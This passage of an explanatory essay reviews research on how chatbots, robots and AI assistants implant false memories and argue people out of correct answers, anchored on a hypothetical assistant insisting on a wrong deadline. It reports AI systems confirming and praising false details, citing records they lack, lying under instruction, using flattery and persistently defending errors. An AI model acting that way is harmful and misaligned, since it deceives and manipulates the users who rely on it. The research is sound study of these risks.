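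However, Vollmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues that doesn't fit so well. Four NAO robots failed to sway adults even when the lines were hard to judge, which is when a second opinion should have been useful. The participants may have doubted that the robots could see very well. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their own participants thought the robots could see.

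How much people conform to a machine seems to depend partly on what they think it is good at. Allan and colleagues describe an experiment by Hertz and Wiese in which people conformed to a computer as much as to a human when counting dots, but less when judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

None of this explains why Bethel's robot failed to mislead witnesses, since they had to rely on memory and a human misled them with the same questions. Bilge Mutlu, who directed a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, suggested in the news article on Mississippi State University's website that people are too unfamiliar with robots to pick up on their behavioural cues. If he was right, robots should mislead witnesses more easily as people get used to talking to machines.

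The human interviewers may also have behaved differently despite the script. A later experiment produced the same pattern with children, and *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (Buchanan, 2017) analyses how the interviewers in that experiment behaved. The human asked more questions than the robot and gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement. The human also brought in more prior knowledge, which the interview protocol forbids. Buchanan concludes that the robot put less social pressure on the children. Modern chatbots are much more like the human interviewer in this respect, because they readily affirm what users say and ask further questions.

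But a source can mislead people without encouraging them. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement supposedly prepared by a robot. The robot looked human, mechanical or something in between. Its appearance made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted it. The statement misled people without any nods or smiles, so the lack of such cues is unlikely to be the whole reason that Bethel's robot had no effect. With such small groups, chance remains a plausible explanation.

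Disliking or distrusting a source may not protect people either. *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026) reports three studies with human interviewers. Participants gave lower ratings to interviewers who presented explicit misinformation, but those ratings were unrelated to how accurately participants remembered the original text. A user could therefore find an assistant annoying and unreliable and still pick up a wrong date from it.

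### A chatbot that confirms the wrong answer

The robbery-video experiment by Chan and colleagues is the best-known evidence that chatbots can distort memory. It included two chatbots and a written survey with the same misleading questions, which allows a comparison between a machine interviewer and a form. Each group had 50 people, and nearly all of them took the test again a week later.

| What people did before the test | False memories straight afterwards | False memories a week later |
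|---|---|---|
| Answered no questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Filled in the written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Talked to the scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Talked to the chatbot that gave feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Participants who talked to the chatbot that gave feedback accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. That figure is a share of the details, so it doesn't show how many participants developed a false memory. News coverage often misreads the paper's percentages, and the paper itself is inconsistent about them.

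The researchers asked people questions such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car, and counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, even if the person only leaned slightly towards yes. They didn't ask whether people remembered the robbers walking up to the shop, so someone who said yes to the car might have lost a memory of them walking, or might never have noticed how they arrived.

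The scripted chatbot didn't mislead people significantly more than the survey did, so misleading questions seem to be about as harmful in a chat window as on a form. This is further evidence that a machine's questions can mislead people. But the experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show whether a chatbot is worse than a person.

When a participant agreed that a security camera had stood where the robbers dropped off their car, the chatbot told them they were correct, praised their attention to detail, and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. Chan and colleagues think this confirmation strengthened the false memories. But the chatbot's reply also mentioned the nonexistent car again, and repetition alone makes misinformation more effective. The experiment didn't separate the effects of confirmation and repetition.

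A week later, the group that had talked to this chatbot had almost the same number of false memories as before. Chan and colleagues suggest that the conversation made these memories more stable. But people who had been asked no misleading questions nearly doubled their errors over the same week, perhaps partly because the first test had asked them about each false detail. As a result, the gap between the two groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. By then, the feedback group no longer had significantly more false memories than the survey group.

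After a week, people who had talked to the chatbot that gave feedback were still more confident in their false memories than those who had answered no questions beforehand, with ratings of 1.12 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 3. Participants' ratings of the AI's trustworthiness didn't significantly predict how many false memories they formed, which agrees with Shao's results.

The researchers designed this chatbot mainly to agree with people, so the experiment tests reinforcement rather than contradiction. But the chatbot sometimes pushed back, and the researchers had instructed it to use phrases such as "not in line with the evidence" when an answer contradicted the supposed facts. One participant, asked about a robber's tattoo, said they weren't sure any robber had one, and in fact none did. The chatbot answered, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have", and added that only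 a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

As in the deadline case, the participant was right to doubt the detail, and the chatbot disagreed and claimed to have records. But here the participant was already unsure, and the chatbot disagreed only once. Chan and colleagues present the exchange as an example and don't say how often such replies occurred or how often they persuaded participants.

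*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) uses a scenario even closer to the deadline case. Participants watched videos in which a healthcare robot tells a fictional user at 4 p.m. that it is time for their medication, although the user remembers that it is due at 5 p.m. The participants had no memory of the schedule, so the study could test whom they believed but not whether the robot changed anyone's memory.

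### False details in conversations, reports and pictures

A chatbot can also mislead people by mixing false points into an otherwise accurate discussion. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 people, who each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK (topics reported by Hedrih, 2026, in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Some participants then discussed the article with a chatbot, others read an AI-written summary, and the rest did neither. The chatbot or summary was honest for half of the people who received one and misleading for the other half, which made five groups in total.

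Everyone then answered 15 questions about the article's contents, five of which concerned misinformation. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories, significantly more than those who had read the misleading summary. Hedrih reports that the summary's effect was too small to rule out chance, although Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe it as an increase in false memories. With 36 people in each group, the study was better suited to finding large effects.

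The misleading chatbot also seems to have affected true memories. People who talked to it remembered the fewest true points of any group, and they were less sure of those points than people in the honest groups. This differs from the robbery experiment, where confidence in true memories did not fall. Perhaps the false points made people doubt their grasp of the whole article. A simpler possibility is that the honest chatbot spent more of the conversation on what the article said, which would have helped people remember it.

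This result is worrying for people who rely on an assistant to discuss what they have read, but it is weaker evidence about firsthand memory. In the deadline case, an article is more like the project plan than the call. The researchers tested people immediately, so we don't know how long the effects last.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, found that errors in an AI-written document can affect memory after a longer interval. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. People whose report contained misinformation remembered the incident significantly less well than those whose report was accurate, though safeguards such as actively checking for errors largely prevented this. These people hadn't witnessed the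 incident either, and had only read about it.

MIT Media Lab describes a separate experiment in which participants saw the original images themselves, did an unrelated task, and then saw either the same images or versions that AI had altered. The altered versions increased false recollections. AI-generated videos based on edited images had the strongest effect, leading to about twice as many false recollections as the unedited images. People were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories.

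With 200 participants, 50 in each group, this experiment is reasonably strong evidence that AI-made pictures can distort memory of something a person has seen. But altered pictures supply visual detail that a typed denial lacks. They are more like the doctored videos in earlier experiments, which seemed to be a record of the event itself.

### Working with an AI on what you remember

People also use AI to help them write down what they remember, and ordinary editing can introduce wrong details. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery. After 15 minutes, the participants used GPT-4 to help them write a witness statement. Thirteen used the ordinary version, and the other 15 used one that followed guidance for questioning eyewitnesses. It asked open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided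 leading ones, such as whether the vehicle was red.

An hour after writing their statements, people in both groups got about 24 of 50 factual questions right. The guided version made no visible difference to accuracy, but with so small a sample, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Nobody wrote a statement without AI, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed anyone's memory.

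Some participants submitted a statement that GPT-4 had written entirely, while others wrote their own and asked it only to improve the language. Some people using the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed, but it could draw only on what they had typed and on what usually happens in robberies.

The two groups did differ in how well they could judge their own memories. Among people who had the guided version, those who felt they clearly understood the incident also tended to remember it better. People who had the ordinary version showed no such link, but among them, those who felt clearer about the incident tended to rate GPT-4 as more accurate.

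If larger studies confirm this, it would be a problem for people who settle disputes with an assistant by judging how clear their own memory is. But the researchers compared several measures in groups of 13 and 15, and correlations from such small groups are often unreliable.

The evidence is stronger that people lose track of what came from the AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they saw 40 of their earlier items mixed with 20 new ones. They said which they recognised, and whether the idea and the sentence had each come from them or from working with the AI.

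When people had come up with the idea and written the sentence alone, they correctly identified the source of the idea 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence themselves, they were right only 37.7% of the time. They had to choose between themselves and the AI, so they presumably made most of these errors by taking an AI-assisted idea for their own. They also overestimated their accuracy on the ideas by 12%.

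People remembered sources worst when they had used the chatbot for only one of the two steps. They did better when they had used it for both, and best when they had worked alone. Source monitoring may explain this, because one clue people use to judge where an idea came from is the mental effort they remember. Writing a sentence about the chatbot's idea takes effort, and a week later people may take that effort as evidence that the idea was theirs.

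The participants were remembering ideas, not events, and nobody had told them they were wrong. But a user who gives in to an assistant often has to act on its answer. If she writes to her team that the draft is due on the 24th and rearranges her week around that date, she is building on the assistant's claim much as the participants built on the chatbot's ideas. She may later remember writing the message but forget that the date came from the assistant.

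## Can a machine talk people out of something they are sure of?

An AI can often talk people out of a correct answer they feel sure of, according to the best available test, by Jones and colleagues. They recorded people's answers and confidence first, then had a language model argue against those answers. Their questions were about puzzles and general facts, though, not memories. In most of the experiments with robots and chatbots, researchers didn't record how sure people were beforehand, and the machines rarely argued.

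### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions, choosing between two options and rating their confidence from 0% to 100%. Half of the questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general knowledge. One described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. Another asked which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forwards. The researchers wanted hard questions, and the 90 students who tested them scored 47% on average, slightly worse than guessing.

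Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the assistant was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. For each conversation, the researchers gave it an answer to argue for, allowed it to lie, and told it never to change its answer. Participants knew only that they would be talking to an "advisor" who might sometimes be wrong.

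Over the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer.

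### Arguing against people's surest answers

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the assistant. As mentioned at the start, the assistant argued against the correct answer each student was most sure of, and persuaded them to switch 42% of the time, even though their confidence in those answers averaged 95%. Of the students who had no conversation and only saw a message stating that the wrong answer was correct, 17% switched.

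A few students would have changed their answers even without advice. Jones and colleagues estimated this share at about 2.8%, assuming that someone with no confidence in her answer would switch half the time and someone completely certain would never switch. No group answered twice without advice, so the estimate is untested, but the true share would have to be many times higher to explain the result.

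The assistant's success depended heavily on its record, but only among students who had received feedback:

| What happened in the first four rounds | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a bare message |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

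The students behind the 67% figure had good reason to give way when the assistant later disagreed with them. In the first four rounds, it had disputed two of each student's answers, and students in this group had learned that it was right both times. The user with the deadline could also have good reason to give way if her assistant has often corrected her and turned out to be right.

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so there is no sign that students trusted a consistently wrong assistant any less. They did seem to notice a difference in the earlier conversations without feedback, where the assistant won 81% of disputes when it argued for the truth and 48% when it didn't. Students also rated the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive, but this didn't make them more resistant in the last round. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure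 enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

If that is right, the user might win several arguments with her assistant and still give way in the next, unless she finds out who was right. She may never find out if the argument is about what was said on an unrecorded call.

People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. The first two experiments ended with the question participants were least confident about, with confidence averaging between 21% and 23%. The assistant won 79% of these arguments when participants had been getting feedback and 89% when they hadn't. In the first experiment, it won 61% even among people who had just learned that it had been wrong four times in a row. Afterward, these people rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

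Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. So confidence gave them only limited protection. People who were wrong stayed easy to persuade however sure they felt.

Feeling sure was also a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. With questions like these, it makes sense to listen to someone who disagrees even when you feel sure. It is much less clear that people should be equally ready to doubt a clear memory of something they heard last week.

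### What the assistant did in the conversations

The assistant could persuade people quickly. In the first experiment, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average and contained about six messages. Longer conversations were no more persuasive in any experiment, and in the second they were slightly less so. People who were hard to persuade may have argued for longer, so this doesn't show that persistence is harmless.

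Despite its instructions, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded, mostly when it was defending something false. It did worst on the sourdough question, where the correct answer is that a jar full on day 10 was half full on day 9. When the model had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. Across the experiments, AI advisors won 71% of the disputes in which they held firm and 8% of those in which they conceded. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most concessions.

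Someone arguing about sourdough can double the quantities and catch the mistake. The user with the deadline has no similar calculation to do, and "the 24th" isn't self-contradictory, so an assistant could defend that date indefinitely.

The researchers also had another AI model label what happened in each conversation. The assistant tended to persuade people more often when it flattered them, for example by complimenting their reasoning, even when the researchers counted only its first message. But flattery may not be the cause, and it doesn't seem to be necessary. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most of the people it disagreed with.

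People who said they enjoy thinking hard were slightly more resistant. Those who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were not, although they gave more correct answers at the start.

### Would a person have done as well?

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online and paired some of them so that one tried to persuade the other, while the rest talked to GPT-5. As before, the advisors argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and every advisor had earlier been right either every time or half the time.

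Across all conversations, participants ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. This includes conversations where the advisor supported an answer the participant had already given. The last conversation is more informative because the advisor always disagreed. When the participant had been right, the AI talked them out of it 63% of the time and the human advisor 33%. Participants' average confidence in this round had been 90%.

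A perfect record helped only the AI. It won 90% of the final disputes after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, counting disputes in which it was right. Human advisors won 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. The AI may have benefited more because people expect software to behave more consistently than humans. Or the human advisors may have undermined their good records, since some had to defend correct answers that they didn't understand. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-5 won 90% of disputes after a perfect record and 74% with people who had no experience of it. But 74% is already high, and Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and is lost when people learn of its mistakes.

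Of the people who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly said afterwards that it was an AI, so mistaking it for a human doesn't explain why they followed it. Its messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisors and used far more mathematics and scientific principles. The humans were also bad at arguing for things they didn't believe, succeeding only 26% of the time when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves.

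These advisors were random members of the public with no special knowledge of the questions, so the comparison doesn't show that people would believe an assistant over a colleague who had been on the same call.

### A model that is trying to win

Jones and colleagues list some features of their experiments that may have made people easier to persuade. They didn't pay participants for correct answers, so some may not have cared much. They also asked for the new answer straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

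Paying people for correct answers doesn't seem to stop an AI from misleading them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did this in a ten-question quiz while an AI or another person tried to influence the participants. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders, who were also paid to succeed. But the researchers didn't ask for answers beforehand, so some of these people would have been wrong anyway. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders didn't.

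More importantly, unlike in ordinary use, the researchers told the model to win and allowed it to lie. When it argued for a wrong answer, it made false claims in 94% of conversations. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, tested AI advice that wasn't designed to mislead. They gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or experience. After answering, participants read an AI model's analysis of the question and could change their answers.

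When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. They also did so 5.6% of the time when the AI was right, so the AI's mistakes can account for only about half of the switching. One participant correctly judged a patient's earwax harmless because the patient could hear well, then changed the answer when the AI suggested that the patient might have undiagnosed hearing loss. In the explanations the researchers analysed, the most common theme was that the AI seemed to be an expert.

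The 10.3% is far below the 42% in Jones's third experiment, perhaps partly because the medical participants knew something about the subject and read a single analysis that couldn't answer their objections. An assistant that makes a mistake and then defends it falls somewhere between these two situations. ChatGPT wasn't told to deceive Husk about "seventeen", but it repeated a false claim as firmly as if it had been.

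Arguments may also work less well on the user with the deadline, who heard the date rather than working it out. The assistant has no evidence about the call, so a single flat denial may be closer to the bare message, which changed 17% of answers, than to a full argument.

An assistant can still argue about the user's memory. It might say that "14th" and "24th" sound alike on a bad line, or that people often mix up dates from different projects. Both statements are reasonable, but neither is evidence that the user misheard. No experiment has tested how well such arguments work.

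### The five o'clock medication

*Who Should I Believe?*, the study mentioned earlier, showed 176 participants a video of a healthcare robot contradicting a fictional user's memory. Participants then put themselves in the user's place and chose between the robot and the memory by saying when they would take the medication.

A majority, 113 of the 176, chose the robot's time of 4 p.m., and 53 chose the remembered time of 5 p.m. The other ten gave a different answer.

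In half of the videos, the robot simply repeated its claim when the user questioned it. In the other half, it explained where the time came from and showed its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. This had a large effect on what participants thought had gone wrong:

| Most likely reason for the disagreement | Robot gave no explanation | Robot showed its records |
|---|---|---|
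| The user made a mistake, such as misremembering | 50% | 22% |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| The robot was at fault | 20% | 19% |

The records didn't significantly change people's decisions. Participants chose the robot's time in 61 of 88 cases when it explained nothing and in 52 of 88 when it showed its records. Making the robot friendlier, with greetings, gestures and sympathetic remarks, had no significant effect either.

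So people can accept a machine's version without blaming their memory. The user with the deadline could do this if the assistant showed her a newer project plan. If it gave only the date, she might conclude that she had misheard.

People's choices were closely linked to what they blamed. Of those who blamed the user, 87% chose the robot's time, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought someone else had changed the information. Many people therefore followed a robot they thought was faulty, which the researchers describe as overtrust. But participants chose a time first and gave their reasons afterwards, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

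Following the robot may also have been sensible. It managed the family's medication, so it was a better source for the schedule than an assistant would be for an unrecorded conversation. People probably dismiss an imaginary person's memory more easily than their own, so the study can't show how often they would abandon a time they remembered themselves.

### Giving way without feeling less sure

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether people switched answers and how their confidence changed in a study of self-diagnosis. In each of eight cases, the 81 participants read a short description of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI voice recommend a diagnosis, with two or three sentences of explanation, and answered again. The AI agreed with their choice in four cases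 and contradicted it in the other four.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. 79% of participants switched at least once after a contradiction. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical, although participants found the human-sounding one warmer and more trustworthy.

Contradiction lowered confidence by only 0.09 points on average, because two opposite changes mostly cancelled out. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident in it, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

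The first of these changes matches one of the four outcomes in the deadline case, in which the user still says the 14th but now feels she should check. The second is more worrying because if a user accepts the assistant's date and feels at least as sure as she did before, she can't tell from her confidence that she has made a mistake.

But the participants had less reason to resist the AI than she does. They weren't doctors, they were diagnosing imaginary patients, and their average confidence before the AI spoke was only about 4.4 out of 7. The researchers also didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the study doesn't show how often people gave up a right answer. The AI made its recommendation only once, so nobody faced repeated contradiction.

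### Fewer people say "I don't know"

When an assistant contradicts her, the user can say she isn't sure and ask her colleague instead of choosing between the two dates. But Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people become much less willing to leave a question open when an AI offers them an answer.

Their five experiments involved 3,132 people and six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that the AI model they used nearly always got wrong. Participants could leave any question unanswered or say they didn't know. In the first experiment, those without AI did so for 36% of questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

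The advice also made people less accurate and much more confident. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with AI got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

These questions are closer to a test of memory than physics puzzles are, because anyone who had seen the films would have had to remember what was on screen. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the AI must have led some people to abandon answers they knew or could have worked out, since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right.

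That is likely, but lost memories are only one possible reason for the drop. The researchers accepted "red" or "white" for the uniform and "green", "brown" or "blue" for a cartoon turtle, so someone who had never seen the films could often guess correctly. People without AI may have made lucky guesses where people with AI gave its wrong answer instead. The researchers didn't record what participants would have answered before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from lost memories and how much from fewer lucky guesses.

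Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked the AI for help less often and gave more correct answers. In one experiment, their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%, well below the 33% that people with the same incentive achieved without it. Reminding people of the payments before every question raised the share of questions they left unanswered from 2% to 8% when AI was available, compared with 41% without AI.

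The AI's advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. With no money at stake, people left only 1% of questions open, compared with 35% when they saw no AI answer. Similarly, the user with the deadline had asked only for a plan when the assistant gave her the 24th as the date.

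## What makes a machine's disagreement harder to resist?

GPT-5 talked people out of correct answers almost twice as often as human advisors did, but that experiment couldn't show why, because the model differed from the advisors in many ways. Other researchers have changed one feature of a message at a time to see how much it sways people. Four of these features are common in AI assistants: they can repeat a claim, word it clearly and smoothly, seem to know a great deal, and sound certain. Most of these experiments used people or written statements instead of AI, and many were about facts or opinions, not memories.

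### One voice, three times

Persistent pushback repeats a claim. In the burglary-film experiment mentioned earlier, Maria Zaragoza and Karen Mitchell showed in 1996 that wrong details mislead people more after three mentions than after one. In ordinary life, though, repeated claims often come from several people, whose agreement is real evidence. It isn't obvious whether people respond to the agreement or just to hearing the claim again.

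Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, separated the effect of repetition from that of the number of sources. People watched a video of a crime and then read three reports by supposed eyewitnesses. A wrong detail appeared in one report or in all three, and the reports came from a single witness or from three different ones. Repeated details misled people more, whether the reports came from one witness or three. In another experiment, people who read the same reports without seeing the video were also more confident in the repeated claims.

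The result has held up fairly well. In *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* (O’Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023), 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery, read three interviews about it, and then chose between right and wrong details. They chose correctly about 70% of the time when no interview had misstated the detail, 56% when one had, for example by giving a false name for the bank, and 46% when all three had. Whether the repeated error came from one witness or three made no significant difference.

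In a second experiment, the witnesses appeared on video, so students could see and hear that they were different people. The number of witnesses still didn't matter. Repetition had a smaller effect than before, and in one of the two comparisons the effect could have been due to chance. Across 19 results from 12 studies, O'Donnell and colleagues estimated an average effect of repetition of 0.38 standard deviations. For the number of witnesses, they had only eight results, from their own study and Foster's, and the average effect was almost exactly zero.

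This makes a single opponent seem harder to resist than Asch's experiment suggested. His students rarely gave in to one person and often gave in to a group, but they answered aloud in front of the people who disagreed with them. For someone reading alone, one assistant that says "the 24th" three times may be about as misleading as three that say it once each.

These figures don't show that repetition makes people lose correct memories, because it could have affected only students who didn't remember the correct details anyway. Students who met the wrong details three times scored 68% on the undistorted ones. By the reasoning used earlier for the hammer and the screwdriver, about 36 in 100 remembered a typical detail and the other 64 guessed, half of them correctly. If all 64 had adopted the repeated error instead, the score would have dropped to 36% without anyone losing a correct memory,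 and it dropped only to 46%.

Researchers also don't know what happens when misinformation about a witnessed event is repeated ten or twenty times, because most studies stop at three. O'Donnell and colleagues say the effect might level off, or even reverse if people grow suspicious. They also point out that their students encountered all three mentions within 10 to 20 minutes. People generally learn better when repetitions are further apart, so a wrong date that appears in a reminder every few days could do more harm than one repeated in a short argument.

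Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them, but the second encounter made the most difference and each later one added less.

### Feeling outnumbered by one person

Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widely shared than it is. In the first experiment in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners about whether the state should preserve open land, then estimated how many homeowners in the state were in favour.

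| What students read | Estimated support |
|---|---|
| One comment from one homeowner | 57% |
| Three comments from the same homeowner | 66% |
| One comment each from three homeowners | 72% |

Most of the students correctly recalled how many people the comments came from. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only those students, so it didn't arise simply because students lost track of who was speaking.

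The paper reports that one person repeating an opinion was, on average, 90% as influential as three people expressing it. That figure seems to compare the final estimates, since 66 is about 90% of 72. Repetition was only about 60% as influential when measured by the increase over a single comment, because three comments from one homeowner raised the estimate by nine points, while comments from three homeowners raised it by 15.

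Knowing the truth helped people resist only briefly. In a later experiment, Princeton students read comments in favour of opening professional schools, such as a law school, at their university. They already knew that most students there opposed the idea. When they estimated student support immediately, three comments from one student had no more effect than one comment. When they first spent about five minutes on an unrelated news article, the three comments raised their estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale.

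Weaver and colleagues think that students at first realised why the opinion felt familiar and allowed for it, but that once they had read something else, the opinion still felt familiar and the reason was less obvious. If memory for a conversation works the same way, the user with the deadline might easily trust her own memory during the argument but be more likely to doubt it an hour later, when she is thinking about other work. But these students were estimating other people's opinions, and the experiment didn't test whether they changed their own.

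### Why a familiar claim feels true

Psychologists explain most of these results by fluency, the ease with which people process a statement. A claim is easier to process when someone has met it before. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people notice this feeling of ease more readily than its source, so they tend to treat it as information about the claim. This is often reasonable, because a coherent argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one. But ease can also come from things unrelated to truth. Weaver and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to believe statements that rhymed or appeared in an easily readable colour.

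People tend to believe repeated statements more than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The estimated average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies had exaggerated it. The effect was about as strong for false statements as for true ones. Rewording a statement didn't weaken the effect, so an assistant that repeats a claim in slightly different words would probably still make it more believable.

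The effect can also last. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later, and found the effect each time.

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, seem truer even to people who knew better. The study of climate claims found a similar effect for opinions, with repetition increasing belief in sceptical claims even among people who accepted climate science.

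A rating can move a little towards "true" while the person still thinks the statement is false, so the effect of repetition doesn't mean that people stopped knowing the right answer. In the deadline case, a user might find "the 24th" slightly more plausible each time but still say "the 14th" if asked.

A better reason to doubt that illusory truth explains much about pushback is that, in most of these studies, people first meet the statements with no reason to question them. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when people just read or heard the statements, and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one was. When people had to judge whether the statements were true when they first saw them, the effect fell to 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero. When the statements had been marked as false, repetition on average made people believe them less.

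A user who disputes a date is already judging whether it is true, so on this evidence the assistant's repetitions might have very little effect on her during the dispute. They could matter more if she never notices the wrong date, for example in the title of a project plan she opens every morning. Some of the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed also suggest that the benefit of judging a statement early fades after about two days.

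Almost all of this research tests the repetition of a bare claim. An assistant usually gives reasons as well, and it isn't clear whether they would strengthen or weaken the effect. Reasons might weaken it because the user can examine and reject them. But Ye and colleagues describe a theory on which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, so that a statement seems true when it fits well with what a person already has in mind. If the assistant plans a review for the 20th and a final check for the 23rd, those plans give "the 24th" connections that a bare date doesn't have.

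### From feeling true to feeling remembered

Fluency can affect memory more directly, because people also use it to judge whether they have come across something before. Weaver and colleagues describe recognition experiments in which people wrongly thought they had already seen an item because it was easy to perceive. The user might make the same mistake and think she heard "the 24th" on the call because it comes to mind easily.

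She is probably less likely to make that mistake if she remembers why the date is familiar. In a 1989 experiment by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, which Weaver and colleagues also describe, people read a list of names that weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They then judged which names on a second list belonged to famous people. When the second list followed immediately, they knew where they had just seen the earlier names and weren't misled. When it came a day later, they were more likely to think those names were famous.

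This is a fairly good model of how a user could later mistake a disputed date for a remembered one. On the day of the argument, she knows that "the 24th" came from the assistant. A week later, she may know only that she has come across it. The experiment with AI-assisted ideas described earlier suggests that people do lose track of a chatbot's contributions over a week. But the people reading names had no competing memory, whereas the user remembers a voice saying "the 14th", which she can weigh against the feeling of familiarity.

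### Polished and lengthy answers

Assistants write clearly, rarely make grammatical mistakes, and can rephrase anything the user didn't follow. If fluency makes claims more believable, this should make them more persuasive than a colleague typing in a hurry. No experiment has isolated this effect in a dispute about memory.

The closest evidence on fluency is a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people had more confidence in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, although the longer explanations were no more accurate. But a long explanation usually takes more effort to read, so people may instead take length as a sign that the model has worked hard or knows the subject well.

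GPT-5's long answers might help explain its success, but they also contained more mathematics and science than the human advisors' messages, so length may have had little effect.

In the self-diagnosis experiment, an assistant with a human-sounding voice was no better at changing people's answers than one with a mechanical voice. This suggests that a pleasant delivery has limited power to persuade when the content is the same, though it is only one small study.

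### Seeming to know better

Someone can have authority about an event because they had a better view of it, or because they seem clever or official in general. A better view is a good reason to defer to them, but seeming clever or official often isn't, and the assistant in the deadline case has only that second kind of authority.

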